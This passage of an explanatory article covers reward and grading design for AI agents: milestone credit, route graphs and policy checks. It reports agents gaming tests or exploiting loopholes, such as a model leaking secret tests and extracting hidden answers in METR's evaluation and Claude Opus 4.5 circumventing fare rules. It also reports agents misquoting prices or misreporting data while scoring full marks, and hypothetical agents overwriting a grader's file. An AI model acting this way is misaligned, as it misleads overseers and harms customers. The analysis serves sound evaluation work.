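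Their practical version ignores that actions can undo facts. Once a fact becomes true it stays true, so the program only has to keep adding facts until the goal appears or nothing new can be added. This makes the goal easier to reach than it really is, so if the goal is still out of reach without a certain fact, that fact must be a landmark.

The shortcut can miss landmarks, though. Suppose an agent must pay for a flight and a hotel from an account that holds enough for either one but not both. The agent has to top up the account, but a program that ignores spending never subtracts the first purchase from the balance, so it doesn't report "account topped up" as a landmark. For a milestone reward, missing a landmark is safer than reporting a false one, because it only reduces partial credit and doesn't take credit away from a valid route.

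### When routes share nothing before the goal

Both landmarks in the meeting task are parts of the goal. Rewarding them separately gives half credit to an agent that moves the meeting but forgets the attendees, but doesn't help an agent that can't yet do either. If the task were only to move the meeting, no state before the final one would be a landmark, and landmark rewards would be the same as outcome reward.

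Some tasks have landmarks earlier on. In Varricchione and colleagues' bridge-building task, both kinds of bridge need wood, so "has wood" is a landmark and rewarding it favours neither route. "Has iron" and "has grass" are not landmarks, because each is needed for only one kind of bridge.

Planning researchers also use disjunctive landmarks, which are sets of facts, such as "has iron or grass", where every plan must achieve at least one fact in the set. A designer could give the same reward for either material, so the agent would get a signal on both routes. But the designer must know both routes in advance and may have to add another fact to the set for each newly discovered route.

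### Inferring milestones from groups of runs

Most language-model agents work in environments for which nobody has written such a model. An alternative is to infer milestones from runs that succeeded. Qian and colleagues do this with the group of eight runs that the agent makes on each task during training. Their software merges identical observations into a graph, with a link for each observed move from one observation to the next. It then scores every state that a successful run visited before the end:

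score = success-rate gain + coverage + 0.25 × connectivity

The success-rate gain is the success rate of the runs that visited the state minus the whole group's success rate, or zero if the difference is negative. Coverage is the share of successful runs that visited the state. Connectivity is the number of links into and out of the state, divided by the largest such number among the states that successful runs visited.

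This score favours states that separate successes from failures, so it can rank an unnecessary state above a necessary one that failed runs also reach. Suppose four of the eight runs succeed. Leaving connectivity aside, a state that all eight runs visit scores 1. A state that three of the successes and none of the failures visit scores 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, even though one run succeeded without it.

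Qian and colleagues therefore check whether moving into each candidate state brings the agent closer to a successful end, and whether that move led to success more often than other moves from the same state. They add the resulting milestone credit to an existing method, GraphGPO, which gives a move more credit when it leaves fewer steps to a successful end. The table shows the success rate after each addition.

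| Credit used in training | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a successful end (GraphGPO) | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones added, all with equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Scores adjusted by the local checks | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Adding the candidates with equal weight made the agent slightly worse in both environments, so appearing in a successful run is weak evidence that a state is worth rewarding. The full method beat GraphGPO by 3.1 points on ALFWorld, or about four of the 134 test tasks, and by 3.8 points on WebShop. The WebShop gain is over Qian and colleagues' own rerun of GraphGPO, and GraphGPO's published WebShop result, 78.65%, is level with the full method's. Qian and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so the differences could partly reflect chance.

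### Seven runs by one route and one by another

Suppose an agent moves the meeting and notifies the attendees in all eight runs of a group. In seven runs, it uses the calendar and mail apps. In the eighth, it drags the event to its new time on the calendar's website, which sends the notices. The two routes take the same number of steps and share only their first and last screens.

Since every run succeeded, the success-rate gain is zero for every screen. Each screen on either route has one link in and one link out, so connectivity adds 0.25 to each score. The app screens score 0.875 + 0.25 = 1.125 and the website screens score 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375. The local checks measure equal progress on both routes and leave this three-to-one ratio unchanged.

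The distance credit is also equal, so only the milestone credit distinguishes the two opening moves. With the ALFWorld settings, opening the calendar app gets an advantage of about +0.08 and opening the website gets about −0.53. Training makes the agent less likely to open the website because fewer runs happened to use it, even though it worked as well as the apps.

If the website route were one step shorter, the distance credit would favour it instead. *MileGPO* can therefore protect a rare shortcut, but it puts a rare route of equal length at a disadvantage.

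A stricter rule would keep only the conditions that every successful run meets. The table shows the result of applying this rule to the conditions from the meeting example, assuming that a run that drags the event never opens the event's page.

| Condition | Successful runs that meet it | Kept by the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar app opened | 7 of 8 | no |
| Event page opened | 7 of 8 | no |
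| Mail app opened | 7 of 8 | no |
| Event set for Thursday 15:00 | 8 of 8 | yes |
| Attendees notified | 8 of 8 | yes |

Here the rule keeps the two landmarks and rejects the other three conditions. Without the website run, it would have kept all five. It also works only on facts that hold across different screens. A program that compares whole observations would treat the moved event as one state in the app and another on the website, so it would find nothing in common between the two routes.

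### Milestones that follow the agent's best run

ADMIRE, a method by Zheng and colleagues, takes milestones from the agent's own successful runs. GPT-4o writes the list of milestones from one run's action descriptions and screenshots, using placeholders for details such as names and dates. After a later success, they prompt GPT-4o to assume the list is good enough and to change it only if the new run shows a simpler, more precise or more effective way.

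A small language model awards credit by converting the description of the agent's action and the next milestone into lists of numbers and measuring their similarity. A similarity above 0.75 counts as a match. On 500 pairs labelled by people, this rule was right 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds. GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time but took 780 seconds. Since only the next milestone can match, a wrongly rejected action can also block credit for everything after it.

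Every step in a successful run gets a credit of 1 for the outcome, and a step that matches a milestone gets up to 0.3 more. In a failed run, every step gets 0.3 times the fraction of milestones the run reached, and a step that matches a milestone gets up to 0.15 more. These are the starting weights, which shrink during training. A step in a failed run can get at most 0.45, which is less than any step in a successful run gets.

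When several routes succeed, the method still favors the listed one. Suppose four runs of ten steps all succeed. Three follow the listed route and match its four milestones perfectly, and the fourth takes another route and matches none. The method normalizes rewards across all 40 steps, which gives the 12 matching steps an advantage of +1.53 and the other 28 an advantage of −0.65. Every action in the alternative run therefore becomes less likely. Shrinking the weight doesn't help, as with GRPO on whole runs.

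If GPT-4o rates the alternative as better and rewrites the list, the alternative gets the higher reward instead, even if both routes are equally good. On the same four runs, its four milestone steps would get +3.00 and all other steps −0.33.

### What the comparison with fixed milestones shows

Zheng and colleagues compared these adaptive milestones with fixed ones that people wrote under the same instructions. They trained agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on AndroidWorld and also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, a set of short web tasks not used in training.

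| Agent and test | Before training | Outcome reward | Fixed human milestones | Adaptive milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, AndroidWorld | 18.1% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 7B, AndroidWorld | 32.8% | 39.7% | 41.4% | 44.0% |
| 3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 52.1% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 57.6% |
| 7B, MobileMiniWob++ | 57.6% | 51.1% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

Adaptive milestones did slightly better than fixed ones in three of the four comparisons. Each 2.6-point gap on AndroidWorld amounts to three tasks. The exception was the 7B agent on MobileMiniWob++, which completed about two more of the 92 tasks with fixed milestones. Updating the milestones seems to help a little, mainly on the tasks used for training.

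In another test, the 3B agent trained on a fixed list of the milestones the 7B agent had ended up with. It solved 27.6% of AndroidWorld tasks, one task fewer than with the human milestones and four fewer than with its own adaptive ones. Adaptation may therefore help less by finding better milestones than by keeping the list matched to what the agent is currently doing. If better milestones were the main benefit, the stronger agent's final list should have done well.

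A case study of one task, deleting a note, fits this explanation. With fixed milestones, the agent often matched the first two of the four and rarely matched the later ones. With adaptive milestones, it kept matching all four. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent had drifted from the fixed path and stopped receiving its rewards. This is direct evidence that fixed milestones can stop matching what a competent agent does. The high counts for adaptive milestones are less informative, because GPT-4o revises the list to fit the agent's runs.

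These tests don't measure whether a milestone is necessary. Human experts rated the final lists 4.42 out of 5 on average, but they judged whether the steps were accurate, sensibly ordered and at the right level of detail. "Mail app opened" could score well on all three even if it isn't necessary. At any given time the list still describes one route, so the comparison supports updating a recording as the agent improves but doesn't show how to reward several routes equally.

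Inferring milestones from successes also provides none for tasks the agent has never solved, which need them most. By the end of training, 92.7% of tasks had a success from which to write a milestone list, and the rest had no milestones. In *MileGPO*, a group with no success likewise has no candidate milestones.

### Merging several recordings into a graph

A designer can instead record several routes before training starts and combine them. The software represents each distinct screen as a node and each action that leads to another screen as a link. It merges recordings wherever they pass through the same screen, so an agent can begin as one person did and continue as another did. If three shared screens divide two recordings into four stretches each, and the recordings differ on every stretch, the merged graph contains 2⁴ = 16 routes.

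The difficult part is deciding when two screens are the same. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares their page structure, characteristic text, app name and on-screen components. The benchmark contains 249 phone tasks that older adults in China described in interviews. For 119 of them, many involving payments or private accounts, annotators recorded several ways to do each task and the software merged the recordings.

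*ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) merges screens in three stages. First, a language model describes each screenshot, and software picks out pairs with similar descriptions. Next, a model that reads images judges whether an action that changes something, such as adding a product to a cart, occurs between the two screens. If so, they are not merged, even though they look almost alike. Finally, people check the results.

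Merging states that only look the same would create routes that don't exist. A calendar screen can show the meeting on Thursday at 15:00 both before and after the attendees are notified of the change. If the software treats these as one state, the graph contains a path where the agent changes the time, skips the notices and still reaches the end. Whoever builds the graph has to record whether the notices were sent, because the screen doesn't show it.

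### What the graphs cost and what they leave out

For their 175 tasks, Song and colleagues asked trained operators to complete each long task in several ways on real phones, taking a screenshot at every step. A model filled in the actions between screenshots, and the researchers checked every run. They then had models attempt the same tasks and added the places where the models departed from the recordings. Most departures were mistakes, and correct routes that the operators had missed were extremely rare.

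That is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Song and colleagues worded the instructions to keep the number of correct solutions small, and the models could act only through the screen. An agent with scripted access could take routes that were unavailable to the operators and these models.

*MobiFlow* (2026) reports needing much less work. One of its tasks, posting a comment on the social network Weibo, takes about 15 steps. According to the paper, seven recordings covered all the valid routes, and building and checking the graph took less than ten minutes. At ten minutes each, its 240 tasks would take 40 hours. The paper says a few recordings were enough because few elements on each screen matter to a task and different routes soon lead back to the same screens. Across 30 popular apps, an average screen had 55.8 interactive elements, of which only 1.7 were relevant to a given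 task.

The graph covers every valid route only if its designers correctly judged which elements are relevant. When an agent tries an action that is not in the graph, the simulation may leave the screen unchanged or show a blank one, because the designers assume the action is wrong. The same happens when the action is valid but the designers overlooked it.

Software can also explore an app without following human recordings. *Mobile-Bench-v2* (2025) scores agents against several routes per task. According to Song and colleagues, the routes come from a graph of pages that an earlier project collected by exploring apps systematically. This allows for a large benchmark of 12,856 tasks in 49 apps. *MobiFlow* argues that because *Mobile-Bench-v2* assesses the routes separately, the agent can't interact with the environment as it would on a phone.

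A check that accepts several routes can still depend on the recordings. In *ElderBench*, each action must match a link in the graph, with some tolerance for the position of a tap and the wording of typed text. The best agent on these tasks completed 31.1%, while the best agent on the benchmark's 130 live tasks completed 76.2%. Zhan and colleagues say that the matching rule may explain part of the gap, but the two sets also use different tasks and apps. MobiBench scored the same tasks both ways, so it gives clearer evidence of how much a missing action lowers the score.

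A merged graph can also be used to give partial credit when recorded routes have no landmark in common. *MobiFlow* measures an agent's progress by comparing the shortest remaining distance to the goal with the distance at the start. This measure still does not count progress on an unrecorded route until that route joins a recorded one.

### Searching for a route that avoids the milestone

The landmark test is easy to run on a merged graph. The designer removes a state and checks whether any path still connects the start to the goal. If none does, every route in the graph passes through that state. But valid routes that haven't been seen yet may avoid it. Milestones that a program infers from an agent's own runs have the same problem.

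Collecting more runs helps only slowly. If one successful run in eight uses the calendar's website, a sample of eight successes will miss that route 34% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it requires 23 successes. For a route used in one success in a hundred, it requires 299. These figures assume that how often the agent uses each route doesn't change. If training rewards the app screens, the agent uses the website less often, and more successes are needed to see that route.

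A single successful run that avoids a state shows that the state isn't a landmark, so looking for such a run is more efficient than collecting more of the usual runs. A designer who suspects that "mail app opened" is route-specific can disable the mail app and give the task to an agent, or to a person who hasn't seen the recording and may use any permitted tool. If either succeeds, the milestone should be removed. If both fail, it may still be unnecessary, since they may not have thought of the calendar command. The designer doesn't need to test "attendees notified" this way, because the user asked for it.

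## When the route itself should be prescribed

A valid alternative route must reach the goal without breaking the task's rules, and a check on the final state often can't show whether the agent broke any. An agent could issue the scripted calendar command even though the user's employer forbids it. An agent without permission to edit the event could make the whole calendar public, change the time and then restore the privacy setting, but anybody could have read the calendar while it was public. An agent could also find the file where the grader looks up the event's time and write "Thursday 15:00" there without moving the meeting.

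All three runs pass the outcome check, and tests for unintended changes, such as AppWorld's, would also miss the public calendar. To catch such runs, a grader has to check what happened during the run, and the designer has to make this possible without tying the agent to one recorded route again.

### Perfect scores with broken rules

*PROBE* (2026), a method for auditing agents, separates "capability success" from "operational policy compliance". An agent achieves the first if the final state matches the user's request, and the second if its whole run follows the rules on matters such as confirmation, disclosure and privacy.

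In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents completed a task but failed in other ways on τ-bench, the simulated airline and shop. They ran three models four times on each task. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent followed policy in its actions, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They call a run that completes the task but fails any of these six checks a corrupt success.

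| Model | Shop, all successes | Shop, no violations | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In the shop, Mistral ranked above Kimi on plain success but below it when violations were counted.

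In one airline run, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his consent, and then charged him $209. The cabin, passenger and bags all ended up as the task required, so the run got full marks. In another, GPT-5 looked up a customer whose record showed regular membership, then transferred her to a human colleague and described her as a Gold member. The expected result was an unchanged database, so this run also got full marks.

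Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. But many of the violations have little to do with the route. Of the 178 errors in their counts, just over half are false statements about policy or data. About 28% are policy breaches, including forbidden offers as well as forbidden actions. A grader can catch a misquoted price by comparing the agent's message with the tool's output, without restricting the order of the steps.

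*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher rate. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge runs against them. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs (83%) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model.

The most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. This happened in 128 of the model's 140 runs and need not affect the result. On seven occasions, another model, o4-mini, made changes to an account without the required identity check. A single violation rate counts both kinds equally. Sharma and colleagues suggest that written policies should distinguish mandatory constraints from optional guidance.

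One part of AgentPex also has the single-route problem. It uses a language model to predict the sequence of tool calls for each task, then flags departures from that sequence. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, and AgentPex flagged it for not looking them up again afterwards. Checking again may be prudent, but unless a rule requires it, the predicted sequence is just another annotated route, written by a model instead of a person.

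Violations are rarer when the grader checks only a list of specific prohibitions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, has 165 tasks with at least one forbidden action, forbidden argument or protected piece of data. Agents broke no prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 attempts at these tasks. This figure includes failed attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates of corrupt success, but it suggests that those rates depend heavily on how broadly a study defines a violation.

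### Upgrading a ticket in order to change it

People sometimes disagree about whether a run broke a rule at all, as with Claude Opus 4.5's run on a task in τ²-bench's airline test. A distressed customer wants to move a basic economy booking to another date. The policy doesn't allow flight changes on these tickets, so the expected answer is a refusal. But the policy does let customers change cabin on any ticket, and change flights on tickets above basic economy. The model upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights, and the benchmark scored the run as a failure.

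Anthropic published two accounts of this in November 2025. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the launch announcement, calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and quotes the model's reasoning, including the point that this would cost the customer more money. The announcement adds that in other contexts, clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, where a model games the rules or the objective.

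Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the same model, describes the behaviour as exploiting a loophole to reach an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In some versions of the upgrade route, the model afterwards moved the customer back down to basic economy, which left them with a basic economy ticket on different flights, the same result as a direct change.

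If the solution is legitimate, the answer key is wrong, and the grader should accept either a refusal or an upgraded booking on the new date that the customer agreed to and paid for. Training on the old key would penalize the agent for finding a valid alternative.

If the solution is a loophole, the grader should reject it, but the policy should state what the agent must prevent. When Anthropic tested a policy stating that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Even then, the grader doesn't need to prescribe a route. It can check that no booking that started as basic economy has had its flights changed, whatever steps the agent took.

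The loophole reading seems better supported when the customer downgrades afterward, because they keep none of the upgrade that made the change permissible. If the customer pays for economy and stays there, the policy's wording leaves open whether this is a loophole. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, asks whom the model should be aligned to, since the customer and the airline want different things.

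The choice also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline test that deals with the loopholes and several other faults.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5 on the original test and scored more than 10 points higher on the corrected one. The table doesn't show how much of this came from the loopholes. Anthropic advises against using the airline test to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

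### One model, three time horizons

Accepting or rejecting certain routes can have a far larger effect than this. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

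METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
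|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and the tasks are the same. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating runs as failures, but this may understate what the model can do, since it might also have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

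A training reward has to apply the same rule to every run. If an outcome check accepts a stolen answer, that run gets full reward, and if no other run in the group succeeds, GRPO reinforces every action that led to the answer. A stolen answer can be identical to an honest solution, so a better test of the result wouldn't help. The developer has to keep the answer out of the agent's reach or examine how the agent obtained it.

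METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. If a task's instructions don't specify whether the agent may read the test files, both the agent and the grader have to guess.

### Forbidding one ordering

Outcome reward can also teach an agent to skip a precaution. Suppose a support agent has to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund, each step reduces the reward by 0.02, and one customer in a thousand is an impostor. If refunding an impostor forfeits a success reward of 1, skipping the check loses an average of 0.001 per run but avoids the 0.02 step penalty. The agent therefore earns more reward by skipping the check, even though the company may lose far more from refunding an impostor than the reward reflects.

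The designer could prescribe the whole route from a recording: look up the order, verify the customer, check the refund period, issue the refund, send a confirmation. That allows only one of the 120 possible sequences of these steps. A constraint such as "no refund before identity is verified" allows 60. If the designer also requires the confirmation to come after the refund, 20 remain. The agent can still look up the order first or last, or skip the lookup if the customer has already supplied the details.

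A constraint also avoids rewarding the precaution itself. A milestone for "identity verified" gives the agent a reason to verify every customer, including one who only asks about opening hours. Under the constraint, the agent needs to verify identity only before issuing a refund.

Even when a step should be required, the rule needs careful wording. Anthropic's sample refund grader requires a call to an identity tool but doesn't specify the order, so it could pass a run that verified the customer after issuing the refund. It would also fail an agent that verified the customer through another approved method. A rule that prohibits refunds while the customer's record is unverified avoids both problems.

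One of Cao and colleagues' airline cases shows that a route can satisfy written constraints and still fail a comparison of database states. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a basic economy booking. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered to sell her a separate ticket for $186, which the airline's policy allows. The task's written constraints said only that the agent should not cancel the original booking or change its flight, so a new ticket satisfied them. But the benchmark also compared the whole database with one in which nothing had changed, so the sale would have reduced the score from 1 to 0. The run scored 1 only because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the purchase, before the agent could make the booking.

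Constraints, like ToolSandbox's forbidden events, are no use alone, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 876 attempts at policy-constrained tasks failed. In 644 of these, the agent broke no prohibition but left some required work undone or did it wrong.

### Rewarding success and penalizing violations

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, combines the two kinds of check in one formula:

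reward = *u* − λ × *v*

Here *u* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 otherwise, *v* is the number of tool calls that break a rule, and λ sets the size of the penalty. No term depends on a recorded route, so two valid runs get the same reward even if they take different routes.

The size of the penalty λ matters most when successes are rare. Suppose one run in a group of four succeeds by breaking a rule once, and the other three fail without breaking any. With λ = 0.5, the violating run earns 0.5 and the others earn 0, so its group-relative advantage is +1.73 and training reinforces the violation. With λ = 1.5, it earns −0.5 and its advantage is −1.73. If a rule must never be broken, the penalty for one violation has to exceed the reward for success. An agent that hasn't found a permitted way to succeed will then learn to do nothing, which is right if the task is forbidden but wrong if it is just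 difficult.

Yu tested the idea on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tools' replies. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each domain, and software turned it into rules. Some reject a call if a stated condition holds, and others, as in the refund example, reject it unless a condition holds. Instead of optimizing the formula directly, Yu trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own runs. The preferred run in each pair had succeeded without a violation, and the other stopped just after a forbidden call.

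On tasks that Yu held back from training, the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, while task completion rose from 35.5% to 39.9%. When the rejected runs in training were ordinary failures that broke no rules, the trained model still broke a rule in 31.9% of its runs. Most of the drop in violations therefore came from the information in the rules.

The average hides a serious loss on travel tasks that required the agent to change something, where completion fell from 64.3% to zero in the one training run for which Yu reports this breakdown. On similar office tasks, completion rose from 12.9% to 23.7%. Yu concludes that the rules are most informative when the training data show the guarded actions in both permitted and forbidden situations. If the bookings in its training data are mostly violations, an agent could learn never to book.

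A constraint that is too broad can also reject valid runs. The rules would have blocked a call in 71 successful training runs, and 26 of those runs involved a change the user had asked for. The designer can look for such mistakes the same way as for route-specific milestones, by collecting successful runs that the check rejects and asking whether a person would reject them too.

### Rules that the agent cannot see

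Some rules depend on facts the agent can't see. For example, an employer might forbid sending meeting notes to contractors, but the address book doesn't show who is a contractor. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on 60 risky cases of this kind. GPT-5.4 broke the rule in 58, and even the most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, broke it in 54. It also made the most errors on safe cases, getting 8 of 60 wrong.

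Penalizing these violations in training could only make the agent more reluctant to send notes to anyone, because it still wouldn't know which colleagues are contractors. The developer has to give the agent that information or have the software block the message.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied fixed checks that block a forbidden tool call before it takes effect. These checks help only if the software can tell from the recorded state whether the rule applies, the tool would otherwise have allowed the call, and the tasks lead agents to attempt it. A rule against acting before the customer is verified can meet these conditions, but a rule against misleading the customer about the price is harder to enforce with a fixed check because it requires a judgment about meaning.

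Where such a check works, it can also raise the success rate because a forbidden change often leaves the data in the wrong state. Developers can also combine blocking with training. When Yu kept the rules active after training, the rules intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2%.

### When the procedure is the task

In some work, a few prohibitions are not enough because people need to know that every step took place. A company may require one employee to request a payment, a second to approve it and a third to release it. If one agent does all three, the supplier receives the same amount and the balance is correct. But the auditor needs evidence that separate people looked at the payment, so their checks are part of the task too. Similarly, a laboratory repeating another's measurement may have to follow its protocol exactly, since a different method could make the results incomparable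 even if both methods are sound.

The case for prescribing full procedures in such work rests mainly on argument rather than experiments. Sharma and colleagues mention auditability as a reason to check how agents work, but they ran their experiments on customer service and didn't measure whether stricter procedures make audits more reliable.

A compulsory step is a landmark, so rewarding it doesn't penalize valid alternatives. But the list of compulsory steps should come from the written procedure rather than a recording of someone following it. A recording of the payment might show the second employee opening a spreadsheet before approving, because that employee likes to compare figures there. The designer can ask the person responsible for the procedure whether a payment approved without the spreadsheet would be rejected. If not, opening it is a habit and should earn no credit. The agent's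 instructions should include every step that remains on the list.

Even a compulsory procedure may not fix the order of every step. Two reviewers might be able to sign in either order, as long as both sign before the money is transferred. The check should test whether approval was recorded under the name of someone authorized to give it, not just whether the approval form was opened.
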